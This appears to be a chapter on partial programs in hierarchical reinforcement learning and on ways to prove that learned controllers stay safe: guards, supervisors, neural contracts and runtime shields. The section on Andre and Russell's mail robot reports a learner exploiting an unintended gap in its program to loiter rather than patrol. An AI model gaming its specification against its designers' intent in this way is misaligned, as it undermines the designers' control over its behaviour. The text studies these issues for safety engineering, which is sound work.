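  (loop until (at place)
    do (action (choose '(N S E W)))))       ; CHOICE POINT: which direction?
```

Each "choose" is a choice point, and everything else is fixed. The taxi serves one passenger at a time and always drives to the passenger before attempting a pickup. A completion of this program consists of a rule for picking passengers and a rule for picking directions.

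These rules can depend on the state of the world and on the state of the program, which includes the line it has reached, the values of its variables and the subroutines in progress. Marthi and colleagues call the combination a joint state. The program's state matters because the best direction from a given square depends on whether "nav" is heading for the passenger's origin or destination.

Every time step carries a penalty, and each drop-off earns a reward that depends on the passenger's generosity. Even in this small world, the best choice of passenger isn't obvious, because a generous passenger may be going to a corner far from the next fare.

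### Reducing the problem to its choice points

Parr and Russell proved that running a partial program in a Markov decision process creates a new decision problem, whose states are the joint states of the program and the environment. In most of these states, the program permits only one next step. Removing those states leaves a smaller problem containing only the choice points. The number of time steps between choice points can vary, which makes this a *semi-Markov* decision process. Its best policy is the best completion of the program.

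The agent can learn this policy without constructing the smaller problem. It uses a form of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(w, c) of the total future reward from making choice c at choice point w and choosing well afterwards. After each choice, the agent follows the program to the next choice point, w', and keeps two running totals on the way. R is the reward collected since w, and D is the discount, which makes later rewards count for less. They start at R = 0 and D = 1, and each time step with reward r and discount factor γ updates them:

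R ← R + D·r

D ← D·γ

Steps that happen only inside the program take no time and change neither total. When the agent reaches w', it updates its estimate for the earlier choice:

Q(w, c) ← (1 − η)·Q(w, c) + η·[R + D·(the largest Q(w', u) over all choices u)]

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence.

For example, suppose the taxi is one square west of its passenger and chooses to go east. The move costs 1 and brings the taxi to the passenger, so "nav" ends. The pickup also costs 1. Then "nav" starts again with the passenger's destination, and the taxi reaches a new choice of direction. With γ = 0.9:

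R = −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9

D = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

If the old estimate was 4, the best estimate at the new choice point is 10, and η = 0.5, then the new estimate is

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1.9 + 0.81 × 10) = 5.1

The agent stores no value for the pickup itself, because the program left nothing to decide there.

This process converges with probability 1 to the best choice at every choice point. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, enough exploration of every choice, and a learning rate that shrinks suitably over time. The proof is short because the agent receives, on average, the same rewards as it would by acting directly in the smaller problem, where an existing theorem guarantees that Q-learning converges.

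The resulting policy is *hierarchically optimal*, meaning that no policy consistent with the program has a higher expected reward. This guarantee holds in the limit of infinite training, so it doesn't bound how much training the agent needs to perform well.

### Ignoring what doesn't affect a decision

Even the smaller problem can be large, because each choice point includes the whole state of the world. The aim of Andre and Russell in their 2002 paper was to let each decision ignore irrelevant details without losing hierarchical optimality. ALisp does this by splitting each value into three parts:

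Q = Qr + Qc + Qe

Qr is the reward while the agent carries out the choice, Qc is the reward from then until the current subroutine ends, and Qe is all the reward after that.

When the taxi chooses a direction, Qr is the reward for that move and Qc is the total reward for the remaining moves in "nav". Both depend only on the taxi's square and its destination. Qe includes every later fare, so it can depend on almost anything. But "nav" always ends with the taxi at its destination, so if there is no discounting, Qe is the same for all four directions and doesn't affect which one is best.

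On a six-by-six grid with two passengers, the world has 15,552 states. A choice of direction depends only on the taxi's square and its target, which have at most 36 × 36 = 1,296 combinations, and what the taxi learns about driving to a place applies to every passenger. Adding a fuel gauge would prevent this simplification, because different routes would leave different amounts of fuel, and Qe would matter again.

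### A maze and a mail robot

Parr and Russell tested their machines on a maze with about 3,600 states, in which each move has a 20% chance of going sideways. The agent had to choose a direction at every intersection and one of four strategies when it met an obstacle. Two of the strategies back away and two follow the wall. Learning with the machines took 270,000 steps to reach a level that ordinary Q-learning took 9,000,000 steps to reach. Q-learning still had not matched the machines' final result after 20,000,000 steps. Parr and Russell acknowledge that the gain reflects the knowledge that the designers put into the machines.

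Andre and Russell tested their approach on Deliver-Patrol, a simulation of a robot in a building of similar rooms. The robot delivers mail and can pick up occasional rewards by patrolling four locations. It must also keep its battery charged and its camera lens clean, and avoid hitting walls and furniture. Their program fixed how to cross a room, when to clean the lens and when to interrupt a patrol for mail. It left the robot to learn the route between rooms, the order of the patrol and how to balance the time saved by moving fast against the risk of collisions.

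| | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| States in which the agent must decide | 38,400 | 7,816 |
| Values to learn | 307,200 | 15,800 |

The program reduces what the agent has to learn from eight values per state to about two per choice point, and the agent learned far faster with it.

The program consisted of nine machines, whereas Parr and Russell's original language would have needed 63. Having fewer machines makes the program easier to write but doesn't speed up learning, because equivalent programs in the two languages leave the same choices open.

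### The robot that stayed in the mail room

Andre and Russell wrote the program assuming that the robot should patrol whenever it had no mail to deliver. But in this world the robot lost reward for delays in delivering mail, so the best behaviour was to wait in the mail room until mail arrived.

The robot learned to wait in the mail room without breaking the program. When there was no mail, the program started a patrol, which called a navigation routine, Nav, with one of the four locations as the destination. Nav left the route to learning and did not require it to reach the destination, so the robot learned to make choices inside Nav that kept it in the mail room. When mail arrived, the program interrupted the patrol, and the robot was already in the right place.

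In another experiment, Andre and Russell tightened the program to prevent loitering. The robot then used Nav to travel to the given destination, as they had intended, but its policy no longer earned the most reward possible.

The convergence theorem applied both times. It concerns the policies that a program permits, which can include some its author never had in mind. Neither the name "Nav" nor the author's idea of a patrol limited the robot. Similarly, the taxi program's author may want everyone to get a ride eventually, but the program allows the taxi to pass over the least generous passenger every time.

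Andre and Russell suggest a debugging cycle in which the designer examines what the agent has learned and adjusts the program. This can fix behaviour that someone notices, but it gives no assurance about behaviour that hasn't appeared. To rely on a partial program for safety, a designer would have to prove that every completion is safe, and neither the 1997 nor the 2000 paper attempts this.

The main aim of partial programs was faster learning. The description of ALisp's public code, *programmable-reinforcement-learning*, also gives the aim as more efficient reinforcement learning. Hierarchical optimality concerns reward and does not guarantee safety.

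### What related methods leave open

Other methods divide the work between programmer and machine differently. *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1998) describes *options*. In their simplest form, the programmer supplies a complete policy for each subtask, and the agent learns when to use each one. In MAXQ, which Thomas Dietterich developed in the late 1990s, the agent also learns how to perform each subtask, and the programmer specifies only when it is finished and how desirable each way of finishing is. Golog is a programming language for agents whose programs can range from a fixed list of actions to an open-ended search for a goal, according to *Logic, Probability and Action* (2020). A Golog system typically fills the gaps by reasoning from a logical description of what each action does, whereas ALisp learns from experience. In a program sketch, the programmer writes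 the general form of the code and leaves holes for a search algorithm to fill. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one method that uses a trained neural policy to guide this search.

Defining a subtask by its goal, as MAXQ does, would have made it clear that Nav was supposed to arrive somewhere. But MAXQ optimises each subtask without regard to what comes after it, so each subtask can be optimal while the whole is not, as Dietterich explains in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. In the taxi experiments by Marthi and colleagues, a learner that ignored Qe in this way was too willing to accept generous passengers going to remote places. Dietterich warns that badly chosen constraints lead to a worse policy with any of these methods.

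### Partial programs since ALisp

The original line of work continued for some years. *Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Marthi et al., 2005) extended ALisp to agents that control several things at once and tested the extension on a complex computer game. In *Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Keepaway* (2017), Bai, Russell and Chen wrote an abstract machine for one player in a simulated soccer exercise and ran several copies of it together. But the approach did not spread widely at first: Bauer, Erwig and colleagues observed in *Adaptation-Based Programming in Haskell* (2011) that only AI experts had used it, on a limited number of problems.

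*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes abstract machines as "early approaches". More recent methods often search for the program as well, whereas originally a person decided the structure before learning began. *DiPRL* (2026), for example, learns policies in the form of short programs made of if-else rules.

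*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) still separates structure from details but uses software to write both. An AI coding agent writes a policy for a game character with one hole. A search program then fills the hole with one expression after another, runs each completed policy in the game and records its reward. The coding agent can revise the structure and try again. A person can still read the result, but its fixed part no longer reflects a human designer's decisions about what to rule out.

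Choice points have also returned in programs built around language models. In Laurent and Platzer's *Oracular Programming* (2025), a programmer writes a strategy with unresolved choices, and a language model helps resolve them while the program runs.

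## Proving a partial program safe whatever it learns

Training might fill a choice point with any rule, so a designer who wants a guarantee in advance has to allow for the worst one. One way is to suppose that an adversary makes every open choice and tries to cause a violation. If the adversary can't cause one, every completion meets the requirement, and nobody has to examine the learned part. Because the adversary may choose differently each time the program returns to the same choice point, the proof also covers an agent that is still learning or that tries random actions to learn.

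One requirement for the taxi program from the previous section is that the taxi attempts a pickup only where the chosen passenger is waiting. The line before the pickup calls "nav", which ends only when the taxi has arrived. An adversary who picks the directions can make the taxi drive in circles, but can't make the program reach the pickup line before the taxi arrives. The requirement therefore holds for every completion, provided that the test for arrival is correct and passengers stay where they are. A second requirement, that every passenger eventually gets a ride, fails because the taxi could circle forever. The same analysis, done before training, would have shown Andre and Russell that their mail robot's Nav routine might never arrive.

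### Every completion or just one

Synthesis is a different task. As Manganaris and colleagues describe it, a synthesis tool generates a program that is correct by construction, so it needs to find only one. For a partial program, the two claims are:

- Verification: for *every* completion, every run meets the requirement.
- Synthesis: for *some* completion, every run meets the requirement.

Suppose the cart is at d = 6 with v = 3 and all three actions are available. The synthesis claim is true, because a cart that brakes every second stops at d = 3. The verification claim is false, because a cart that accelerates every second reaches d = 2 and then d = −3. Knowing that a safe completion exists doesn't help much if training produces a different one, which a reward for speed makes likely. The designer has to remove some choices to make the stronger verification claim true.

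### The cart's guard

A guard is a condition that an action must satisfy before the program offers it to the learner. In the style of ALisp, the whole cart program could be:

```
(defun drive ()
  (loop
    do (action (choose (permitted d v)))))  ; CHOICE POINT: which change of speed?
```

Here "permitted" returns every action a whose new speed, v' = max(0, v + a), satisfies

d ≥ v'(v' + 1)/2

The right-hand side is the distance the cart covers if it moves at speed v' for one second and then brakes every second until it stops. This is the condition derived in the discussion of barrier certificates, where every step that meets it preserves the invariant

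d ≥ v(v − 1)/2

and so keeps d at zero or more. The guard also always permits braking. If v is at least 1, braking gives v' = v − 1, and the guard requires d ≥ (v − 1)v/2. That is exactly the invariant. If v is 0, the cart stays at rest, and the guard requires only d ≥ 0. The program therefore never runs out of actions.

A cart that starts in a state satisfying the invariant never goes through the wall. At d = 6 with v = 3, the guard works out as follows:

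| Action | New speed v' | Distance needed | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate (+1) | 4 | 10 | refuses |
| Coast (0) | 3 | 6 | allows |
| Brake (−1) | 2 | 3 | allows |

The proof does not depend on how the learner chooses between coasting and braking. It would be the same length whether a table made that choice or a network far too large for any verifier. However, a cart that never moves also satisfies the requirement, as does one that brakes to a halt and stays there, so whether the cart does anything useful depends on the learning.

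### Tools for the proof

When the states are few enough to list, a model checker can replace the adversary by exploring every permitted action from every state it reaches. This treatment of open choices is called nondeterminism. With the guard in place, a cart that starts at d = 6 with v = 3 can reach only 13 states, and d is at least 0 in all of them. There are infinitely many possible runs, because the cart can wait at a standstill for any length of time, but they all stay within those 13 states.

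Real cars have continuous positions and speeds, so a list won't do. Differential dynamic logic is a language for stating and proving facts about systems that mix program steps with continuous motion. In this logic, v := \* gives v an arbitrary value, and ?Q discards every run in which Q is false. Together they express a guarded choice point. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the idea with a toy car that must keep its position p above zero and sets its speed directly, at least once every T seconds:

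(v := \*; ?(p + Tv > 0); move at speed v for at most T seconds)\*

The final star means "repeat any number of times". After t seconds the car is at p + tv, which lies between p and p + Tv. Both are positive, so the car is safe at each decision and between decisions.

If α stands for this program, [α] p > 0 means that p is positive after every run, and ⟨α⟩ p > 0 means that p is positive after at least one run. A guarantee over all completions has the [α] form.

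For the main proof, Prebet and colleagues model a car that follows another along a single lane. The car ahead may accelerate or brake at any moment, as hard as it physically can. A car at position x with speed v that brakes at rate b stops at x + v²/(2b). The guard therefore compares two stopping points:

x₁ + v₁²/(2b₁) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2b₂)

The subscript 1 marks the following car, 2 marks the car ahead, and L is the length of a car. The guard sets b₁ to the weakest braking guaranteed for the following car and b₂ to the strongest braking possible for the car ahead. Another term allows for the distance covered before the next decision. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, runs the main proof in about 15 seconds. The proof covers a trip of any length and leaves the braking rates, car length and reaction time as symbols, so it applies to cars with different values for them.

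### Leaving the learner as much freedom as safety allows

The cart's guard refuses an action only when a crash would be unavoidable afterwards. If d < v'(v' + 1)/2, the cart would end the second with d' < v'(v' − 1)/2, and it would go through the wall even if it braked every second from then on. Any looser guard would therefore be unsafe. A guard that permitted only braking would also be easy to prove safe, but it would needlessly refuse some safe actions.

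Control engineers worked on this problem long before neural controllers. In the supervisory control theory of Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham, a system called the plant produces events, and a supervisor can disable some of them. The plant then determines which of the enabled events happens, as Reniers and Cai (2024) explain in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*. In a partial program, the learner makes that choice.

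Some events, such as a machine breaking down, are uncontrollable, so the supervisor has to act before they become dangerous. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, give the example of two users who share one resource but must never use it at the same time. Each user is idle, requesting the resource or using it. If the supervisor can block a user from starting, it needs to only while the other user has the resource. If it can block only requests, it must block a user's request whenever the other user isn't idle, because two waiting users could both start.

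In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham reduced the search for a supervisor to finding the largest legal set of event sequences that the supervisor can enforce without disabling an uncontrollable event. The aim is a supervisor that is safe, nonblocking and maximally permissive (*Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors*, 2020). "Nonblocking" means that the system can always still complete its task, though it is not guaranteed to.

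Later work applies the same idea to agents that learn. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) defines a *multi-strategy*, which allows several actions in a state, and calls it sound if every strategy that uses only the allowed actions is sound. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) describes a method that first computes a permissive strategy, then uses reinforcement learning to search within it for the highest reward. In that setting, a most permissive strategy always exists for safety requirements.

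With probabilities, there may be no single loosest strategy. Suppose a robot passes two shortcuts, each with an 8% chance of a crash, and the requirement limits the total to 10%. Either shortcut alone is acceptable, but taking both gives

1 − 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 15%

A rule that looks only at the current location can allow either shortcut but not both. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (2025) chooses between such rules by allowing as many state-action pairs as possible. Its guarantee holds even if each transition probability is known only to lie within a range. Combining the method with a learning agent is still future work.

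### Contracts for the learned part

A guard needs a safe action to fall back on, and some systems have no obvious one. The alternative is to accept that safety depends on what the learned part does, and to state exactly what the rest of the system needs from it. Engineers call that statement a contract. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, split the proof into two parts:

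ψ(N), and for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f)))

N is the network, S the ordinary software around it, W the model of the world, and Φ the safety requirement for the whole system. The contract ψ mentions only the learned part. A network verifier proves ψ(N). A person working with a proof assistant proves that the whole system satisfies Φ when N is replaced by any function f that meets the contract.

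Their first example is a car that must stay on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the sensor that measures the car's distance from the centre line is off by at most 0.25. Let p₀ and p₁ be the previous and current positions, c the network's steering correction and w the change in the wind. The car tends to repeat its last movement, so its next position is

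p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + c + w

The network sees only the readings s₀ and s₁. The contract requires that whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre,

|c + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25

The numbers work like a budget. The sensor errors can make 2s₁ − s₀ differ from 2p₁ − p₀ by at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind adds at most 1, so

|p₂| < 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3

The next reading is then within 3.25 units of the centre, so the contract applies again. The car therefore stays within 3 units of the centre for as long as it drives. Daggitt and colleagues proved the system safe in the proof assistants Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

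Their larger example is a network that sets drug doses. It has five inputs (the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white-cell count, age and weight) and two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. The contract is

current concentration + peak concentration from the new dose ≤ safe limit

For example, if the limit is 10 and the current concentration is 6, the new dose may add at most 4 at its peak. Doses must be far enough apart that the concentration has stopped rising before the next one. What remains of the earlier doses then only declines, so the total never exceeds the limit, however many doses the patient receives.

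Marabou verified that the network meets the contract, and a Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines established the rest. Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a continuous system with a neural controller is safe for unlimited time. They trained the network from the specification to show that the contract could be met. They modelled the body as a single well-mixed volume of blood. The Rocq proof assumes that Marabou's answer is correct. A network that always prescribed a dose of zero would satisfy this contract, just as a parked cart satisfies the cart's requirement.

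The same division makes updates easier to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a retrained component only has to meet the same contract again, so engineers needn't repeat the proof for the rest of the system.

Networks often fail such contracts. Prebet and colleagues turned their highway guard into a contract and checked two trained networks against it. The first violated it in 14,917 regions of its input space. They then trained the second, a smaller network with two layers of 16 neurons, in a simulator where the other cars often made emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car, yet the verifier found 11,059 regions of counterexamples. Simulations started from those regions produced thousands of crashes.

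Using the condition as a guard worked much better. Without the guard, the first network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs behind a car that braked hard. With it, the network never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

### State explosion and over-restriction

Listing states soon becomes impractical, as it does for teams of robots. Ramadge and Wonham's basic algorithms take time polynomial in the number of states, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of parts. Building supervisors in modules reduces the problem somewhat.

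A deductive proof avoids the list. The cart's invariant covers every distance and speed in a few lines, but someone has to find it first. Finding an invariant took some school algebra for the cart, but it could take a research project for a robot arm working beside people.

Worst-case assumptions also make a guard more restrictive. Suppose both cars on the highway are travelling at 30 metres per second, the following car can count on braking at 4 metres per second squared, and the car ahead might brake at 8. The following car would then need 30²/8 = 112.5 metres to stop, while the car ahead might need only 30²/16 = 56.25 metres. The guard therefore requires a gap of more than 56 metres plus a car length, even before allowing for reaction time. If the designer could safely assume that both cars brake equally well, a car length plus the reaction allowance would be enough. On a busy road, other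 drivers would keep moving into the longer gap.

A guard can also rule out the best behaviour, as happened when Andre and Russell stopped their mail robot from loitering. The learner can't discover that a restriction was unnecessary, because it never gets to try what the restriction forbids.

### Goals the agent must eventually reach

So far every proof has shown that something bad never happens. A *liveness* requirement says that something good eventually does, such as the cart reaching the wall at d = 0. The program above doesn't guarantee this, because the parked cart never reaches the wall. The designer can fix this by permitting only the action +1 when v = 0 and d > 0. The guard allows that action because the new speed of 1 needs only d ≥ 1. The cart now advances at least one unit every two seconds, so it must arrive within 2d seconds, whatever it learns.

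But the cart can no longer wait for a pedestrian. The designer could let it wait for up to ten seconds, but any longer limit would also work, because only an endless wait would stop the cart from arriving. So there is no most permissive strategy. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason why liveness is hard to enforce. The other is that a violation appears only in an infinite run, so watching the cart stand still for an hour doesn't show that it will never move.

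They use *strategy templates*, which mark the moves that make progress and don't let the agent avoid them forever. Their method then raises the probability of those moves by an adjustable amount. For the cart, the rule might be that whenever it is at rest short of the wall, it accelerates with a probability of at least 1%. There is then no fixed limit on how long the cart can wait, but it still arrives with probability 1. The method requires knowing which states can follow which, but not with what probabilities.

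Proofs about larger systems often establish weaker properties. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, studied the hand-written path-following controller of Autoware, an open-source driving system. The liveness theorem has the ⟨α⟩ form, so it shows that *some* run of the model reaches the target. For a partial program, such a theorem would not show that the learned completion ever reaches the target. Ishii's evidence about the actual software comes from monitoring simulated drives, in which the car came within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres of its target positions.

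### Guards that depend on perception

The cart's guard tests d and v, and the proof assumes that both numbers are right. If a learned perception system estimates the distance from a camera image, the guard tests the estimate instead. Suppose the estimate is never off by more than e. The program can then permit an action only if

estimated d − e ≥ v'(v' + 1)/2

and permit braking regardless of the reading. The proof still works, because the true distance is at least the left-hand side, and braking preserves the invariant whatever the camera shows. The cost is more caution. With e = 2, a cart at d = 6 with v = 3 may coast only if the estimate happens to be at its highest possible value, 8.

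The bound e is itself a contract on the perception network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes contracts of exactly this kind, but somebody still has to prove that the network meets them. That runs into the difficulty with cameras described earlier, and an error only modestly above the bound can invalidate the proof. In the crosswind example, if the sensor error were 0.5 instead of 0.25, the budget would come to

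1.25 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 3.75

and the proof would no longer keep the car within 3 units of the centre, although the network would still meet its contract.

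## Blocking unsafe actions at run time

Many agents have no partial program, only a trained network. A shield can still make them safer by checking each action the agent proposes and replacing any that could lead to a violation of a safety requirement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield automatically from the requirement and a simplified model of the environment.

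### Working backwards from the crash

Looking one step ahead isn't enough because, as noted earlier, there are states from which the cart will crash whatever it does. A backward computation finds them:

1. Start with every state that meets the requirement.
2. Remove each state from which every action leads out of the set.
3. Repeat step 2 on what is left until there is nothing more to remove.

Suppose the cart's top speed is 5 and it is never more than 10 from the wall. Then 66 states satisfy d ≥ 0. The first round removes (d = 0, v = 2), because even braking gives v' = 1 and d' = −1. It keeps (2, 3), because braking leads to (0, 2), which was still in the set when the round began. The second round removes (2, 3), and the third removes (5, 4), from which braking leads to (2, 3).

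| Speed | Distances removed in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Distances left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | – | – | – | – | 0–10 |
| 2 | 0 | – | – | – | 1–10 |
| 3 | 0–1 | 2 | – | – | 3–10 |
| 4 | 0–2 | 3–4 | 5 | – | 6–10 |
| 5 | 0–3 | 4–6 | 7–8 | 9 | 10 |

A fifth round removes no states, leaving 46. These are exactly the states that satisfy the cart's invariant, d ≥ v(v − 1)/2, and the procedure finds them without being given that formula. The shield allows only actions that lead to one of these 46 states. Each state has at least one such action, so the shield never blocks every option.

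For less predictable environments, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the environment may do anything the model permits and the agent must always have a safe response. The model must include what can happen, but not how likely it is.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states because each state records both the water level and how long ago the valve moved. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, since 6 litres could flow in before it may close again. It also prevents the valve from closing below 4 litres, since 3 litres could drain before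 it may reopen.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield prevents every violation as long as the environment stays within the model. They also proved that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the model allows an environment in which the agent could no longer be sure of avoiding a violation. Any excess caution therefore comes from the model. If the designer knew the inflow was always exactly 1 litre per second, the shield could let the valve open at up to 96 litres.

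### Filtering before the choice or correcting after it

In *preemptive* shielding, the agent receives a list of the allowed actions and chooses from it, as it does with a guard in a partial program. The learning algorithm must handle a list that changes from state to state. In *post-posed* shielding, the agent proposes any action, and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe. This works with any learning algorithm, and with a trained policy that can't be retrained. Rules that check a language-model agent's tool calls apply the same idea.

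Correcting an action after the agent proposes it complicates learning, because the reward comes from the corrected action. Suppose the reward is the cart's speed, and at d = 6 with v = 3 the agent proposes +1. The shield brakes instead, and the cart earns a reward of 2. If the agent credits that reward to +1, it learns that accelerating here is as good as braking, and may keep proposing +1 forever. The agent could record a penalty for +1 instead, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that its final policy might still contain unsafe actions. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training.

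They tested shields in five simulated settings:

| Setting | Requirement | Time to compute the shield | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | Avoid walls, and never stay on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 seconds | Faster |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | Avoid walls and a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | Faster, but often a worse route |
| Car circling a block | Avoid walls | 2 seconds | Faster |
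| Seaquest, a submarine game | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not too early | Not reported | None |
| Water tank | As above | Under 1 second | Faster |

The shielded agents committed no violations, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. On the smaller grid, Alshiekh and colleagues also tried a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield, but that agent never reached the highest reward.

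A shield can reduce an agent's reward, as it did in the larger grid. Agents that proposed one action at a time, and agents that were penalized when the shield corrected their proposals, settled on a route that was not the best. An agent that ranked three actions by preference and received no penalties found the best route. The shield executed the first safe action on the agent's list, and the agent could learn about several actions from a single step.

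These shields were quick to compute because they left out most details of the environment. The car's shield, for example, tracked only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. In Seaquest, the agent saw only screen images, but the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. The experiment therefore did not address how to get such facts from a camera.

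### Backup controllers and barrier filters

A shield's table of safe states is hard to compute when positions and speeds are continuous. Control engineers have two related designs that don't need such a table.

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller, which may be a neural network, with a simple one that engineers trust. A switch hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. For the cart, the simple controller could brake every second, and the switch would act whenever the network's choice would lead to a state from which braking no longer works. Engineers then have to analyse only the simple controller, not every possible sequence of actions. But the switch may also block safe actions. If a car's simple controller can only brake, the switch must act before the car is too close to an obstacle to stop, even when the car could easily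 steer around it.

A barrier filter changes the proposed action by as little as possible. It uses a control barrier function B, whose condition limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. Suppose a simplified cart sets its speed u directly and B is its distance d to the wall. B then changes at the rate −u, and with α(B) = B the condition is

−u + d ≥ 0, or u ≤ d

If the policy outputs a speed of 8 at d = 5, the filter reduces it to 5. At d = 2, the filter reduces a speed of 8 to 2 and leaves a speed of 1 unchanged. In many systems the condition is linear in the action, so a computer can find the nearest permitted action at every step.

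This B would not work for a cart with ordinary brakes, because it can't slow from 8 to 2 at once. B would have to include the stopping distance, and the earlier difficulties of finding and verifying a valid B apply here too.

### When every action carries some risk

Suppose the cart's brakes fail with probability 0.1 each second, as in an earlier example. A shield that rules out every possible crash has to allow for the brakes failing every second, so it would never let a parked cart start.

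Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare risks. An action's risk is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if

δ × (its risk) ≤ the lowest risk of any available action

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. For the cart at d = 3 with v = 1, the risks are:

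- Brake: 0.0001, because the brakes would have to fail four times in a row.
- Coast: 0.001, because the cart moves to d = 2 and three failures would then be enough.
- Accelerate: 0.19, because the cart moves to d = 1 at speed 2.

With δ = 0.05, the shield allows risks of up to 0.0001/0.05 = 0.002, so the cart may brake or coast but not accelerate.

Jansen and colleagues tested this rule on Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. They estimated how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes. For the classic maze, the full game has about 10⁵⁰ states. The safety model needs only about 10¹², because it leaves out which dots remain. That is still far too many to analyse at once, so they looked only ten steps ahead and computed the shield one position at a time. The results come from 300 training games:

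| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Games won, without → with shield | Average score, without → with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | 4% → 84% | −360 → 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | 4% → 40% | −196 → 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1 hour | 1% → 7% | −221 → −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | 0% → 0% | −129 → 340 |

The shield raised the score in every case, but with three or four ghosts it rarely or never kept the player alive to the end of the game. Ghosts can take more than ten steps to surround the player, and by the time the danger is within the shield's horizon, the player may have no way out.

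In a second experiment, a forklift collected packages in a warehouse shared with other vehicles. Shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit, where the traffic was heaviest, raised the share of runs the forklift completed from 16% to 71%. Shielding more crossings added little.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic weakness of the comparison rule. The rule checks each action separately, so it doesn't limit the risk of a whole run, as with the robot's two shortcuts earlier. It can also be too strict. Staying parked has zero risk for a parked cart, so any δ above zero forbids every action with any risk, and the cart still can't start.

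Heck and colleagues also tested a variant that compares risks by their difference instead of their ratio. In many cases it either blocked as much as a zero-risk shield or blocked nothing. On a power-management problem with a 1% limit on violations, one agent's violation probability stayed at 48%.

They then proved that no shield can enforce a probability limit on every agent without sometimes interfering with an agent that already meets it. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, and the limit is a 50% chance of a crash. In each room, one action always causes a crash and the other is always safe. A robot that chooses the crash in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a robot that chooses it in both always crashes. When a robot in the left room proposes the crash, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right room. To enforce the limit, the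 shield must block the crash in at least one room, so it will sometimes interfere with a robot that would have crashed only in that room and therefore met the limit.

Their own shields respect the limit and accept some unnecessary interference. One version starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run it adds permissions for choices the agent tried to make, provided the worst-case total stays within the limit. In a simulated drone-delivery task with a limit of 20%, an agent that ignored safety crashed with probability 24%:

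| Shield | Crash probability | Proposed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-risk | 0% | 21% |
| Comparison by subtraction | 24% | 100% |
| New, built during operation | 16% | 54% |
| New, built from earlier logs | 20% | 66% |

The new shields need a record of the run so far and up to about 430 megabytes of memory, compared with about 10 for the simpler ones. They still made at least 700 decisions per second on models with up to 87,000 states.

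### When the world departs from the model

A shield can stop blocking unsafe actions when its environment model is wrong. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, if the environment does something the model rules out, the game counts as won and the shield allows every action from then on. This makes sense in the proof, which covers only environments that fit the model. But in a real tank with a leaking valve, the shield would stop protecting the system just when something had gone wrong.

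*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) introduces a method called justified speculative control. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes its two monitors. A *controller monitor* checks that each action is one that a verified controller could have taken. A *model monitor* checks that the outcome is one that the model of the environment permits. While both checks pass, the agent learns freely among the verified actions, and the safety proof applies. If the model monitor detects a mismatch, the agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn how to return to conditions that the model covers. Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simple model of adaptive cruise control.

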